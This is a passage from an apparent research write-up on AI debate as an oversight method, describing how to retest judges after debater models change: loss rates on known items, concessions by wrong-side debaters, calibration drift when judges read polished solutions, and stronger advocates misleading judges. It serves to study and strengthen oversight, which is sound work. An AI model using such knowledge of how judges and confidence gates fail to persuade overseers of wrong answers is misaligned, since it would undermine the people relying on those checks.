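One-sided conversations are good evidence about consultancy, but they can't show what happens in debate when both sides improve together. The stronger cases might offset each other, or the judge might follow whichever side had more material to work with. Costello and colleagues followed each misleading conversation with a correction. In the first study, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. That is encouraging for debate, but the correction came last and people learned that the first conversation had misled them, while a debate judge gets no such notice.

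### What to measure after a model change

The first measurement to repeat is the loss rate on a fixed set of known items, because reusing the same items makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose a judge loses 12 of 400 known items with the old debaters and 24 with the new ones, and 6 of those are the same items. Then 18 items were lost only with the new debaters and 6 only with the old ones. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 2% of the time. The items should stay private so that new models do not train on them. With human judges, the experimenter needs either new items of similar difficulty or new judges.

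If the judge changes too, the experimenter has to test again which items the new judge knows the answers to. The experimenter also has to retest when the judge checks solutions written by the new model, because a judge that could spot the old model's mistakes may miss the new model's.

The loss rate can also be low because the debaters are not really arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, which made judges look more accurate. Suppose the debater on the wrong side concedes in 40% of debates and the judge loses 3% of known items overall. If no losses follow a concession, the loss rate is 5% in the debates where both sides make a case. A later model that never concedes would therefore raise the overall loss rate to 5% without being any more persuasive. The experimenter should count concessions and refusals separately,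 since GPT-5.2's behaviour shows how much they can differ between models.

Known items can't show a change in the correction rate, because the judge starts with the right answer. Measuring that change requires a second fixed set of questions that the judge usually gets wrong alone. Neither set represents the workload, so the experimenter should also repeat the pilot's count by confidence band on a fresh random sample. That sample should include the most questions from the bands on either side of the threshold, because changes there move the threshold.

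Whether new AI systems can change the gate's calibration depends on when the judge reports its confidence. If the judge answers before seeing anything from the AI systems, new debaters cannot affect calibration, and only the losses and corrections in each confidence band need measuring again. If the judge reads the new model's solution first, calibration may change. A judge who was right on 90% of the old model's solutions that it rated at 90% confidence might be right on only 78% of the new model's more polished solutions rated with the same confidence. A gate that skips assistance at 90% would then leave more than twice as many mistakes unexamined.

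All of these tests should use the same combination of models that will be in service. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o did better as a judge with a stronger consultant than with a weaker one, while Qwen2.5 7B was equally swayed by both. *Jagged Judges* found that Claude Opus was better at changing the verdicts of judges from its own model family than those of other judges, but this pattern did not hold for every model. Replacing only one of the two debaters adds another risk, because the stronger model could mislead the judge if it is defending the wrong answer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models as judges of legal arguments, the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time.

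Before a new model arrives, an experimenter can get some warning by having the current debaters write 16 versions of each speech and using the most persuasive one. If losses on items with known answers rise sharply, the threshold has little margin, and the next model should be fully tested before anyone relies on it. When the judge's verdicts are used to train the debaters, the debaters keep changing, so the experimenter should repeat the test on these items at regular intervals. Kenton and colleagues note that without labelled answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and begun to fall.
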